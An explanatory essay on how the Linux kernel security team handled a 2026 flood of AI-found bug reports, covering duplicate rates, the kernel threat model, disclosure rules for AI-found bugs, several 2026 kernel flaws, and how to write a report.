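*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study from 2017, estimated how often different people find the same vulnerability, long before these AI tools existed. It examined 207 exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016, and the vulnerabilities behind them. The study divided that period into intervals and calculated what share of the vulnerabilities the group was holding had become public by the end of each interval because someone else had found and disclosed them. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over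 the full 14 years, the share was 40%.

Boeck objected that nobody could know how many of the vulnerabilities outsiders had found without seeing every group's discoveries. The objection is sound because, as Ablon acknowledged, the study compared one private collection with public information, so it could not count vulnerabilities that other groups had found and kept secret. The 5.7% is better understood as the share that others found and made public, and the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher.

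*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate reports in the records of four software projects. It counted a duplicate only when two different parties had reported the same vulnerability.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | With a duplicate report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
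| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that the paper's original Chrome data included duplicates filed by Google's automatic testing system and repeated reports from the same person. Anyone counting AI-generated reports would also have to exclude repeats, since one person can easily run a tool several times and send several versions of a bug.

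The corrected figures probably miss some duplicates. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. People also have little reason to report a bug after a fix comes out. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project might fix a bug in as little as seven days, which would leave little time for a second report.

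Kernel developers also fix bugs quickly, which may be why Tarreau remembered no duplicates from the years before AI tools. At two or three reports a week, the list received 100 to 150 a year, so a duplicate rate of 12.7% would have produced at least a dozen duplicates a year. Either the kernel's rate was much lower or Tarreau had forgotten a few. Either way, daily duplicates are a large change for a list where fixes take only days.

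The security team has not published a count of duplicates, so there is no reliable percentage for the change. Tarreau's remarks allow a rough estimate. If the list received five to ten reports a day in early 2026 and at least one of them was a duplicate, then duplicates made up at least 10 to 20% of the reports. Torvalds's complaint in May suggests a much larger share by then. Calculating it would require monthly totals of reports, separate bugs, and bugs that already had a fix when reported, which the team could release without revealing any confidential discussion. The date of each report and the tool behind it would also show how many duplicates came from a rush to try a new model and how many from people scanning old code.

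## Deciding whether a bug is a security bug

Anyone who finds a kernel bug first has to decide whether it is a security bug. Most reports that reach the security team describe ordinary bugs misclassified as security bugs, which the Linux kernel documentation attributes to "a lack of awareness of the Linux kernel's threat model". This was partly understandable, because the project did not publish a general threat model until May 2026.

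Tarreau wrote the kernel's rules for deciding whether a bug is a security bug. His first draft, of 26 April, was one long paragraph in the reporting guide, based on the idea that a bug is not a security bug if the reporter has "to first undermine the system they are attacking". Kroah-Hartman asked him to turn the paragraph into a list and expected it to become a separate document, because USB, PCI and other subsystems each need their own rules. By 9 May Tarreau had put a short definition in the guide and moved the details to a new file. Torvalds merged both on 15 May, two days before he complained about the security list. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, had wanted to publish the text quickly "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026).

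### The definition

Under the guide's definition, a bug belongs on the security list if it is urgent, is easy to exploit, represents "an imminent threat to many users", and gives an attacker "a capability they are not supposed to have" on a properly configured production system. Before writing to the list, reporters should consider whether the bug lets an attacker cross a trust boundary, a line between levels of permission that should stop them.

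"Capability" here means anything an attacker can do. Linux developers also use the word for a permission that grants part of the administrator's power. For example, a program with CAP_NET_ADMIN can reconfigure the network, and one with CAP_SYS_MODULE can load new code into the kernel. The administrator's account, root, normally has all of these permissions.

The definition requires a judgment about urgency as well as permissions, and a bug can meet the permissions criterion without being urgent. For example, a flaw that lets one user read another's files, but only on a type of server that a few dozen laboratories own, would be a real vulnerability but would not threaten many users. The documentation now separates the two questions more clearly. In May the list of exclusions had the heading "What does not constitute a security bug", and in a later version the heading is "What classes of problems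 are not considered vulnerabilities". Reporters can therefore use the threat model to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, and the guide to decide whether it is urgent enough for the list. Neither text gives a number for "many users" or a measure of "easily".

The guide also treats a bug that nobody can reproduce as unexploitable by definition, and so not a security bug. This reasoning is doubtful, because a bug that depends on rare timing may not trigger when developers run the reporter's reproducer, yet still be exploitable by a patient attacker. The rule makes more sense as a way to sort reports, since developers can't confirm a fix for a bug they have never seen happen.

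### What the kernel protects

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes a machine that several people share, with an administrator who controls permissions. On an ordinary processor with default settings, the kernel guarantees "user-based isolation", which means that unprivileged users can keep other unprivileged users from accessing their stored files, their programs' memory and activity, and their communications.

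It also guarantees "capability-based protection". Users without elevated capabilities may not alter the kernel's configuration or memory, give anyone additional capabilities, or bring the system down by crashing it or exhausting its resources. Without CAP_NET_ADMIN, they may not change the network configuration or intercept other users' traffic. The May text tied the general protections to a single capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Corbet corrected this within days because several other capabilities confer similar power, according to the change history in the Linux kernel documentation (2026).

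The attacker in this model is mainly someone who can already run programs on the machine and wants to do more than their account allows. The document says little about remote attackers, although someone who took over a machine by sending it network packets would plainly break the same guarantees. The administrator does not count as an attacker, and the model assumes that the hardware follows its specifications. Developers usually add mitigations when a processor leaks data between programs, but the document calls these "best-effort measures" rather than a guarantee.

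### What the threat model excludes

The threat model lists eight classes of problems that are not vulnerabilities.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Kernels that no longer receive updates; settings that lower security; debugging features; staging drivers; modules from outside the official source code |
| Excess of initial privileges | Anything root does; actions by a user who already has the privileges for them |
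| Out of production use | Attacks that need a silent laboratory, billions of attempts or a machine that does not exist |
| Hardening failures | Getting past an extra layer of defense "with no demonstrable exploit path" |
| Random information leaks | Scraps of data that the attacker cannot choose; kernel memory addresses |
| Non-conforming devices and media | Malicious disk images; fake USB devices |
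| Physical access | Attacks that involve modifying the hardware or connecting specialized equipment |
| Functional and performance regressions | Anything that proper permissions and limits can mitigate |

Staging drivers are drivers that developers do not yet consider ready for general use. Some entries are easy to apply too broadly. The debugging exclusion covers bugs that occur only when a feature such as KASAN, a detector of memory errors, is on. It does not apply if KASAN reveals an error that also happens without it. The entry on hardening failures includes "missing argument checks", but only those with "no immediate consequence". It does not cover the webcam driver's missing length check, which allows eight bytes of adjacent memory to be overwritten.

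Other entries weigh the attacker's effort against the reward, as when an attacker builds a fully working keyboard emulator to retrieve seven bytes of leftover data.

Developers still want to hear about excluded bugs. Tarreau told Kroah-Hartman he had tried to say "this is a bug and it is worth reporting", but without involving the security list. The fix may even get a CVE, because the team that assigns CVEs uses a broader standard.

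### Four examples

Suppose an ordinary user on an office server runs a program and gains CAP_NET_ADMIN. The user can then interfere with everyone's network traffic, which breaks a guarantee in the threat model. If the program works reliably on the default settings of a widely used kernel, the bug meets the full definition of a security bug. The guide gives a nearly identical case, "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN", as an example of how to state a bug's impact.

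Linux can let ordinary users create a user namespace, a compartment in which they have every capability but cannot change the system outside. A program that has CAP_NET_ADMIN only inside a user namespace does not demonstrate a bug, because the kernel is meant to work that way. Before writing a report, the reporter should check that the capability also applies outside the namespace.

In the second example, root writes a malformed value to a device file and the kernel crashes. This is an ordinary bug because the threat model excludes "anything performed by the root user in the initial namespace", meaning outside any such compartment. Root could have shut the machine down anyway. If any user could cause the crash, it would be a security bug. Kroah-Hartman replied "Yes" in June when Askar Safin, a contributor to the mailing list, asked whether a crash caused by an unprivileged program was a security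 bug.

The third bug is in a driver for a network card that nobody has sold since the 1990s. An AI tool finds that any user of a machine with this card could overwrite kernel memory. The flaw crosses a trust boundary, but hardly anyone has the card, so it is not an imminent threat to many users. The guide's rule of thumb is to look for a file that has not changed for more than a year and has a single maintainer, because such code probably has almost no users. Pogorelec reports that under the November revision these bugs need no private report. The rule can mislead, since code may go unchanged because it works well, and one person may maintain a driver that millions use. A reporter who knows that factories still run the old card should mention it.

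A corrupted disk image is harder to judge. Suppose someone prepares a USB stick whose filesystem contains impossible values, and the kernel overwrites its own memory when it mounts the stick (makes its files available to programs). In the May text, such bugs were "generally not security bugs", because the administrator is supposed to control the storage. The later text is firmer. Developers write a driver to a specification, so a bug triggered by a disk that violates it is a regular bug unless the documentation describes that driver as hardened against hostile input. Mounting a disk is also a privileged operation, so the administrator is responsible for its contents.

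On many desktops, however, the administrator never makes that decision. In a 2018 argument over malicious filesystems, Ted Ts'o, who maintains one of Linux's main filesystems, asked how many years or decades the Fedora distribution had been mounting USB sticks automatically. Eric Sandeen replied that decades of filesystem design had rested on one threat model, and that some desktop environments had then made their own choice. Turning off automatic mounting may not work. In a discussion described by LWN, Solomon Peachy predicted that people would learn to turn it back on, and Demi Marie Obenour pointed out that the user may be the attacker and could mount a malicious image to take control of a locked-down machine.

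This disagreement arose over CVE-2025-0927, which Attila Szasz filed for a memory error that a crafted image could trigger in the kernel's code for old Apple filesystems. He filed it against Ubuntu, whose default rules allowed ordinary logged-in users to mount filesystems. The CVE then passed to the kernel project, which rejected it on the day developers fixed the bug. Szasz objected that it was a kernel bug, which is consistent with the threat model, since it classes such errors as regular bugs to fix. The dispute is over who is responsible for the danger to users when a distribution allows something that kernel developers assume only an administrator can do. Under a literal reading of the threat model, the USB stick bug should be reported publicly. But a reporter who can show that an ordinary user can gain root with it on a popular distribution's default settings has good reason to be unsure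 about reporting it that way.

### Why AI tools exaggerate the danger

According to the guide, many AI-generated reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". In April, Tarreau said that reports nobody had checked by hand often lacked context and contained "speculative impact assessments".

For the version of the webcam bug in which only an administrator can name the camera, an AI tool may report that an attacker could overwrite memory, take control of the kernel, steal passwords and move on to other machines in the company. Each step may be possible once the previous one has succeeded, but only an administrator can start the chain, and an administrator can do all of this without the bug.

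A tool that reads only the driver can determine what happens when the name is too long, but not who may open the camera's device file on a normal system, whether distributions include the driver, or how many people own the camera. The definition depends on those facts. The prompt may add to the problem, since asking for the most serious vulnerability implies that a serious one exists. These explanations are likely, but they do not come from a controlled test on kernel reports.

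The guide tells reporters to have the tool read the threat model when evaluating a bug. Tarreau had worried that nobody would follow a link to a second document. Kroah-Hartman answered that "AI tools are good at following links" and hoped that written rules would keep the tools from "hallucinating crazy situations". Tarreau reminded him of "the minority of humble humans still sending honest reports". The threat model should help most when one of its exclusions plainly applies. A tool that compares the webcam report with the exclusions will find the one on users who already have the necessary privileges, but it still won't have information on how many people own the camera.

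A determined reader could also use the threat model's wording to argue that many bugs are security bugs. Safin pointed out that the model promises users "a fair share" of resources, so an unfair scheduler (the code that divides processor time) could count as a security bug. He also noted that the kernel is supposed to stop ordinary users from exhausting its resources, but on default settings a program can do so by endlessly starting copies of itself. Kroah-Hartman called the missing limits "a distro problem, not a kernel problem" and asked Safin to be reasonable, since "this isn't a legal document". A person can follow that advice, but a language model told to find a vulnerability may instead build the kind of argument Safin was warning about.

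Rudra reports that, by Tarreau's account, a fair number of reports in late 2026 still showed no sign that the sender had read the reporting guide. The networking documentation and the guide to submitting patches also listed the security team's address, and Tarreau suggested that people were finding it there without seeing the rules. The November revision removed both references.

### Configurations, containers and combined bugs

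Some people objected that one threat model cannot suit every system that runs Linux. Kroah-Hartman wrote in April that only Android cared about certain attacks with modified USB devices, and that groups who want more protection than the default should send patches. Demi Marie Obenour replied that Chrome OS "definitely cares" too, and that tools like Cellebrite's, which police use to get into locked phones, commonly attack the kernel through USB. Obenour suggested sending USB reports to the Android and Chrome OS security teams, who have a reason to fix the bugs quickly. This would spare the maintainers some work, but it would also give those teams early knowledge of vulnerabilities, which the kernel's security team has refused to give to others.

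Tarreau hoped the document would show distributions where they promise users more than the kernel does. He also expected subsystems to add their own rules, and at least one has begun to do so. Mickaël Salaün proposed adding nearly 300 lines of documentation to set out the threat model of Landlock, a feature that lets programs restrict their own access.

Containers raise a more basic problem about who counts as trusted. A container is a group of programs that runs as if it had a machine to itself while sharing the kernel with the rest of the computer. The threat model for containerd, a widely used program for running containers, treats the kernel-enforced isolation between a container and its host as a trust boundary. The kernel's threat model never mentions containers and leaves the details of user namespaces to a manual page. Many containers run programs as root without a separate user namespace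 and rely on removed capabilities and other restrictions to confine them. Someone who read the exclusion for root literally could dismiss an escape from such a container as something root was allowed to do, while a company that rents out containers would consider it an emergency.

User namespaces can lead to both false reports and missed security bugs. A reporter may mistake the powers a user normally has inside a namespace for a vulnerability, as in the first example. A tool may also wrongly classify networking code that requires CAP_NET_ADMIN as reachable only by administrators. Some kernel code requires the permission across the whole machine, but other code accepts it from a user's own namespace, which any user may be able to create. If a bug in that second kind of code lets the user take over the machine, it bypasses the namespace's restrictions and the exclusion does not apply. Shuah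 Khan, who reviewed the draft, found the original sentence on this point "a bit hard to parse", so Tarreau rewrote it and added examples.

A bug that looks harmless alone may also be dangerous when combined with another. The threat model classes bugs that allow one violation only after another has succeeded as "only weaknesses", and it excludes leaks of kernel memory addresses. For example, one bug might let a user change a value anywhere in kernel memory without revealing where the useful values are, while a second bug reveals an address. Together they may give the user root. Someone who has both can demonstrate the full attack and should report it as such. But if two strangers each find one of the bugs, the person with the address leak will correctly conclude that it is an ordinary bug. The document still requires developers to fix it, but not with the urgency that the combination deserves.

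The security team asks people who are unsure to report privately, because it "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability". The November revision kept this instruction. This makes sense for a single report because an unnecessary private email takes up a little of a few people's time, while publishing details of a real vulnerability could help attackers. But the guide also warns that ordinary bugs sent to the list take up time that other reports need, and someone who relies on an AI tool to judge bugs may be unsure about every one. The guide therefore has a separate rule for AI-found bugs: reporters must treat them as public even if they believe they are not.

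## Deciding whether to report in public or in private

For most kernel bugs, whether to report publicly or privately depends on how dangerous the bug is. Since May 2026, anyone who used an AI tool to identify a bug "must treat it as public". Under the May text of the Linux kernel documentation, the reporter describes the bug on a public list and mentions that a reproducer exists, but does not post the reproducer there because it "could cause unintended harm". Maintainers can ask for it privately.

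Torvalds proposed the rule on 6 May, in reply to Tarreau's documentation patches. Kroah-Hartman answered two days later that he would "violently agree". Tarreau wrote the new paragraph that evening, and Kroah-Hartman approved it the next morning. Kroah-Hartman cited the duplicates and the kind of leak through the models that Stanley suspected. He also argued that a bug found with a model is already public because outside companies at least monitor the output. This last argument is weak, because a company's ability to read its customers' sessions doesn't mean that an attacker knows about the bug, and some people run models on their own computers.

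### The argument for publishing

In Minneapolis, Torvalds said that if you found a bug with AI, "100 other people also found it with AI". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, quotes the remark. Together with Torvalds's message of 17 May, it makes an argument in four steps:

1. Other people already know about a bug that an AI tool has found.
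2. Keeping the report private therefore does little to protect users.
3. A private report delays the fix and causes more duplicates, because reporters can't see each other's messages.
4. Reporters should therefore publish.

The claim that others already know is often true, but "100" is an exaggeration. In the same article, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation puts duplicates at roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs, without giving a source. If 30 of every 100 reports to the list were duplicates, the other 70 would describe separate bugs, and at most 30 of those could have a duplicate. At least 40 of the 70 bugs would then have been reported to the list only once. Other people may still have found some of those bugs, since people who see a fix have no reason to report the bug and attackers don't report what they find.

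Tarreau thinks that if a language model has found a bug, somebody else using one will probably find it too. In a small test, he asked a language model on his own computer to look for one class of bug throughout the networking code, and it found a recently published bug without any hint. The test supports his view, but he reported only one success and did not say how many known bugs the model missed.

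It is less clear that secrecy does little to protect users. Joshua Peisach, who objected to the rule on the mailing list, pointed out that publishing a little-known bug reveals it to many more people. The others who found it may all be researchers who intend to report it. Tarreau replied that criminals were probably using such bugs already and might have been for weeks or months. Neither could prove his point, because attackers don't disclose which bugs they know about.

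A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let q be the probability that an attacker already knows about the bug, and r the probability that one will use it after reading a public report. If a private fix takes T₁ days to come out and a public one takes T₂, publishing means fewer expected days of danger before the fix when:

r × T₂ < q × T₁

Suppose that q is 0.3, r is 0.9, and developers need three days to write a fix on either route. If they release the private fix immediately, the private route is safer, at 0.9 expected days against 2.7 for publishing. If they hold the fix back for another seven days, the private route rises to 3.0 and publishing is slightly safer. With these made-up numbers, publishing helps only because it avoids the embargo. The calculation leaves out the time users take to install the fix, which an embargo can shorten by letting distributions prepare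 their updates.

Most bugs on the security list never have a long embargo, so the risk from attackers is not enough to justify publishing all of them. Reducing the workload is the stronger reason to publish. A public report lets other finders see that someone has already reported their bug and lets any developer help with the fix. If the private list is so full that reports wait for weeks, T₁ grows, and publishing becomes safer as well as less work.

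### How long an embargo lasts

Kernel developers prefer to release a fix as soon as they have one. The reporter or an affected company can ask them to wait for up to seven days, or in exceptional cases up to 14 if everyone agrees that the bug is critical enough. The only valid reason for waiting is to give companies time for testing and large rollouts. The waiting period is counted from the start of the release process, which begins once a robust fix exists, so the bug may already have been secret for weeks.

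The linux-distros list counts differently. Its limit is 14 days from the first message to the list, whether or not anyone has a fix.

Suppose someone reports the webcam bug to the kernel developers on 1 June, and the developers finish a fix on 10 June. They can hold the fix until 17 June, or in exceptional cases until 24 June. If the finder had also written to linux-distros on 1 June, that list's limit would run out on 15 June, and if the fix took until 20 June, the finder would have to publish the bug five days before there was a fix. Reporters are therefore supposed to wait for a fix before writing to linux-distros.

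Even experienced researchers find the two sets of rules hard to combine. In March 2026, the security company Qualys wrote that it would from then on coordinate only with the kernel security team, although linux-distros had been useful for testing patches and preparing updates. *CVE-2026-31431* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the statement. Solar Designer, the pseudonymous founder of Openwall, which hosts linux-distros, agreed that the instructions from both groups discourage researchers from using the list.

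The May rule treats AI-found bugs as publicly known, and developers release fixes for such bugs immediately, so there is no embargo. This fits an old preference for prompt, public fixes. In an earlier documentation patch, Dave Hansen (2018) quoted Torvalds as calling the kernel's policy "timely open fixes", rather than full or coordinated disclosure.

Such fixes once attracted little attention. Torvalds said in Minneapolis that developers used to quietly ask distributions to upgrade without explaining the vulnerability, and that "most of the time, nobody would figure out what happened". But the week before he spoke, developers fixed a bug, and within three hours someone had published a blog post about what the fix implied. With language models, people can work back from a fix to the vulnerability quickly enough to try it on every new patch, so an embargo on the details is of little use once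 the patch is public.

### Four disclosures in April and May 2026

Four serious kernel flaws became public in just over two weeks that spring. Each let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain privileges or read files they should not have had access to.

| Flaw | Found by | AI used? | Told in private | Made public | Fix on that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Theori | Yes, after a researcher's initial idea | Kernel security team, about five weeks earlier | 29 April | In the mainline, but missing from some distributions |
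| Dirty Frag (two flaws) | Hyunwoo Kim | Unclear | Kernel maintainers, 29–30 April; linux-distros, 7 May | 7 May, five days early | One flaw still unpatched |
| Fragnesia | William Bowling of V12 Security | Probably | Apparently nobody | 13 May | Proposed, but in no released kernel |
| ssh-keysign flaw | Qualys | Unclear | Kernel developers first; linux-distros on the day | 15 May | In the mainline, but not yet in distributions |

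Copy Fail had been in the kernel since 2017. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, had the initial idea, and the company's AI tool, Xint Code, helped find the flaw. Borecraft (2026) dates the mainline fix to 1 April. When Theori published the flaw with a working exploit four weeks later, some distributions had no update ready. Developers had not yet copied the fix into older long-term kernels, according to Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited Copy Fail Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover*, so some administrators had to disable part of the kernel's cryptography code instead. SC Media's *Copy Fail bug added to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that on 1 May, two days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using.

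The problem was that the distributions had not heard which of the thousands of recent fixes was urgent, not that anyone had leaked anything. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026) passed on a statement from Brian Pak of Theori, who said that the company had given the security team a fully working exploit and learned only later that such details don't automatically reach distributions. Kroah-Hartman replied in the same thread (Greg KH, 2026) that the team's role ends once a fix is in Torvalds's tree. He did not remember whether the report had included an exploit, because it was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

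Kroah-Hartman had also noted that Copy Fail was one of the few CVEs the kernel project had given a severity score. Solar Designer found that the project had scored 168 CVEs on the same Saturday, 25 April. Copy Fail received 7.8 out of 10 and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8, so nobody could have picked it out by its score. He asked the security team to warn linux-distros about a week before a researcher publishes a flaw of this kind. But Theori, which chose the date and published the exploit, could also have warned the list. Pak later apologized for the chaos and said the coordination model needed to improve, according to The Stack's *Copy Fail exploitation has begun, and Brian Pak is sorry*.

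Kim followed the kernel's usual procedure more closely with Dirty Frag. He reported two flaws privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public networking list without explaining their importance. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim. A fix entered the networking developers' public tree on 5 May. On 7 May Kim gave the details to the linux-distros list, with publication planned for 12 May.

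The plan lasted less than a day. A developer called SiCk saw a public remark that the fix resembled Copy Fail, read the fix, and published an exploit on 7 May. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), SiCk said he had no contact with anyone involved in the embargo, did not know the planned date, and was sorry for undermining Kim's work. The distributions then agreed that Kim should publish everything. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that one of the two flaws still had no patch, so some users learned of a working attack before they could install a fix.

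*Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Solar Designer, 2026) includes an analysis by Kim that traces Fragnesia to the Dirty Frag fix of 5 May. By Kim's account, that fix accidentally made the new flaw usable, so users were exposed for about nine days. V12 Security instead claimed that Fragnesia affected every version that Dirty Frag did. On 13 May V12 published an exploit and a patch together, but Kim found that the patch did not cover every form of the flaw. He advised keeping the affected parts of the kernel switched off for the time being. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* reported no known attacks using the flaw.

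Jan Schaumann (2026) asked in the same thread whether V12 had really given no notice to the kernel developers or distributions. He accepted that embargoes were becoming much less useful, but objected to a "drop it while it's hot" approach that seemed to promote an AI service for finding vulnerabilities. V12 was right to post its patch publicly under the rule that Torvalds merged two days later, but posting the exploit would have broken that rule.

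The ssh-keysign flaw had effectively been public for years. Qualys (2026) learned from a mailing-list discussion that Jann Horn had proposed a patch for it in October 2020, but nobody had merged it. A fix entered the mainline in May 2026, and SiCk published two exploits the same day. Qualys contacted linux-distros that day, and the list's members sent it to the public oss-security list because the exploits were already out. Qualys held back its full account to give distributions time. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* explains that the flaw could let any local user read hashed passwords and the private keys that identify a server. An attacker who had copied a key could keep using it after the update until the server's owner replaced the key.

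The time between a public fix and a public exploit shrank from four weeks for Copy Fail to two days for Dirty Frag and a few hours for the ssh-keysign flaw. James (2026), replying to SiCk, remarked on how fast people were now getting from fix to exploit. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and these were not independent. People had learned from Copy Fail what to look for, and the same person wrote the exploits in both later cases.

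Large users depend on that interval. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers, restarts its machines with new kernels on a four-week cycle. It says the stable kernels have usually contained the fix for several weeks by the time a vulnerability becomes widely known. That schedule does not protect against an exploit that appears the same day as the fix.

The May rule came too late for all four flaws, but it would have changed how Copy Fail was handled. Theori would have had to describe the flaw publicly in late March. The distributions would have known why the fix mattered and had about five weeks to prepare instead of none. Attackers would have had the same five weeks, but without the exploit. The rule would have changed much less for Dirty Frag, because its patches were public from the beginning and revealed the flaw.

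### Objections to the rule

Peisach's concern that public reports inform attackers is strongest for bugs they can exploit without an account on the victim's machine. In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, posted several unpatched kernel vulnerabilities to the main public list, apparently by mistake. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) reports that two had severity scores of 9.0 and could let someone run code on the machine over a network. Under the May rule, anyone who had found those two flaws with an AI tool would have had to describe them in public.

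Kroah-Hartman was less worried about flaws like Copy Fail. He told Vaughan-Nichols that the recent ones were "very minor" because few systems now have users their owners don't trust. That is true of most laptops and many servers, but not of shared machines on which companies run their customers' programs. An attacker who breaks into one program can also use such a flaw to take over the rest of the machine. CISA's listing of Copy Fail shows that attackers have used at least one of these flaws.

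In reply to Peisach, Tarreau proposed keeping reproducers off the lists. He expected this to slow down "script kiddies", people who run attacks written by others, who he thought did the most damage. Torvalds also urged researchers not to publish working exploits. Withholding the code makes an attack harder for unskilled people, but the exploits for Dirty Frag and the ssh-keysign flaw show that a skilled person may need only the patch to write an exploit.

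Some AI-found bugs are also hard to find again. Most of the Mythos-linked bugs, for example, were hard for widely available models to find again. Copy Fail is another awkward case, because Lee gave the tool an idea of where to look, and a person with a generic prompt might never have found the flaw. The rule as written makes no exception for either situation, since it covers any use of AI to identify a bug, from a single prompt to weeks of expert work with a tool's help.

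The opposite mistake is also possible, since an AI tool may easily find a bug that someone found by reading the code. The case for secrecy depends on how easily others can find the bug, and the use of AI is only a rough sign of that. The security team could test this directly by running a common model on the affected code, much as Tarreau did, but doing so for every report would take time and money, and asking reporters whether they used AI is much easier.

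Reporters who want an embargo, or want to keep a finding quiet until a conference talk, can claim they found the bug without AI, and nobody can check. The rule therefore burdens only honest reporters. Long, over-formatted reports may give some people away, but a careful person can rewrite the text. The damage is limited, because a bug whose AI origin is hidden only gets the private handling that every security bug used to get, and the team may notice the concealment when a second report of the same bug arrives.

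The AI rule also conflicted with the advice immediately after it in the May text, which was to report privately when unsure. A reporter who has used an AI tool and is unsure about the result can't follow both. The AI rule uses the stronger word, "must", which suggests that it takes priority. But a cautious reporter would still have good reason to report privately, because a maintainer can ask the sender to post a private report publicly, whereas publishing can't be undone.

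Later edits made this harder to follow. One version of the guide warned that an AI-assisted report "will be posted to a public list", but its instructions for AI assistants were to send the patch to the list and the report only to the maintainers. Tarreau had already told Kroah-Hartman in May that he was starting to find the division between public and private "complicated", but he did not want to delay a text that could already help. A few days later he told Corbet that he wanted a single section on how to choose between the two.

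Peisach asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since code contains a finite number of bugs. Tarreau replied that the developers regularly update the guide as circumstances change.

### The November 2026 answer

Under the revised guide, which Torvalds merged before 7.4-rc5, people who find a bug with an AI tool send the fix through the public patch process, with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a reference to the public patch so that the maintainers can match the two. Pogorelec quotes the guide's reason, that keeping the bug private "would protect nobody" and an embargo would be needless. Reporters "will never be blamed" for following the procedure.

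In May, only the reproducer was private. Now the report is private too, and the public sees a patch that looks much like any other. For the webcam bug, the public message contains a patch that adds the length check and explains that a long name could overflow the buffer. The private message lists the affected versions, shows that any user can trigger the bug, and includes the program that triggers it.

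The procedure exposes the fix to the automated tests that Rudra describes. It also includes a promise that nobody will blame the reporter. This removes one reason to hide the use of AI, since a reporter might otherwise fear being held responsible if an attacker worked out the flaw from the patch.

The split also reduces the conflict with the advice for people who are unsure. They can send their doubts and evidence to the maintainers privately, as the guide still encourages, and only the fix has to be public. The split does not help with bugs that would be hard for others to find, because even someone who is the only person to know about a flaw has to post the fix publicly.

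Dirty Frag is a warning about this approach, because Kim handled it in almost the same way, with public patches and private details. The difference is that the developers no longer rely on keeping details secret when someone could work them out from the patch, so they can merge the fix as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for an agreed date. But users still need time to install the fix, and anyone who recognizes the flaw before then could exploit it.

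Making the report private again also brings back part of the duplicate problem Torvalds complained about. Other finders can't see the report, so they have to recognize their bug from a patch that doesn't mention an attack. If they search the list for the name of the file or function, they should usually find the patch. The arrangement works best when the reporter has a patch to post. The guide welcomes a proposed fix but does not require one for every report, and without a patch, other finders have nothing public to see until a maintainer writes one.

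Distributions gain the least from the change. They can see each fix as soon as it reaches the public list, but only the maintainers receive the explanation of why it is urgent, and the kernel security team still does not warn anyone. A distribution that wants to avoid another Copy Fail has to examine the public patches itself or install all of them.

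## Writing and sending the report

Since November 2026, someone who finds a kernel bug with an AI tool has had to send two emails, a public patch and a private report that refers to it. Most of the work comes before sending either one.

### From a finding to an email

The reporter first checks that the bug is still in the current mainline or the latest stable release. They also note the exact version, such as 7.4-rc5, or the commit ID, a string of letters and digits that identifies a particular state of the source code. A distribution's version number is not enough because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, such numbers are "meaningless to maintainers", who can't tell from them which patches the distribution has added.

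Next, the reporter confirms the bug with a reproducer, which must both trigger the bug and show that it happened. Maintainers accept source code, a shell script or a list of instructions, but not a binary-only program. They also welcome a working exploit and promise not to release it without the reporter's consent unless it is already public.

The reporter then writes a fix, builds a kernel that includes it and runs the reproducer again. A fix is optional for people who found the bug themselves, but kernel developers expect one from anyone who used an AI tool. Even a wrong fix can save time by helping maintainers understand the bug. The patch should include a Fixes: tag, which names the earlier change that introduced the bug. Finding that change also tells the reporter which version was the first to have the bug. For the webcam driver, the patch description might end like this:

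```
Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("examplecam: let programs name the camera")
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana Novak <email address>
```

The second line discloses that a language model helped. In the third, Novak, an invented reporter, certifies that she has the right to submit the code. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, the description should also mention any tool that found the problem, partly so that other developers learn about the tool. Someone looking for unlabelled security fixes could search for these notes, but they also appear on ordinary patches, so they are a weak clue.

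To find the maintainers, the reporter runs get_maintainer.pl, a script in the kernel source that looks up a file in the MAINTAINERS list:

```
./scripts/get_maintainer.pl --no-l --no-r --pattern-depth 1 \
    drivers/media/usb/examplecam.c
```

The first two options leave out mailing lists and reviewers, and the third limits the search to the people responsible for that file. If the script prints no names, the file belongs to a larger subsystem, and the reporter tries again without the third option. Writing to the wrong maintainer does little harm, since the project trusts all of them. Sending a private report to a public list is much worse. The Zero Day Initiative apparently did this in October, according to Slashdot, which suggests that professionals make the mistake too. The reporter needs the mailing lists for the public patch, so they leave out `--no-l`.

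Every report must contain four items:

- the range of affected versions, with exact version numbers or commit IDs;
- a description of the problem, with traces that show it happening and the reason for considering it a fault in the kernel;
- a reproducer;
- the conditions that the bug depends on, such as configuration options, permissions or timing.

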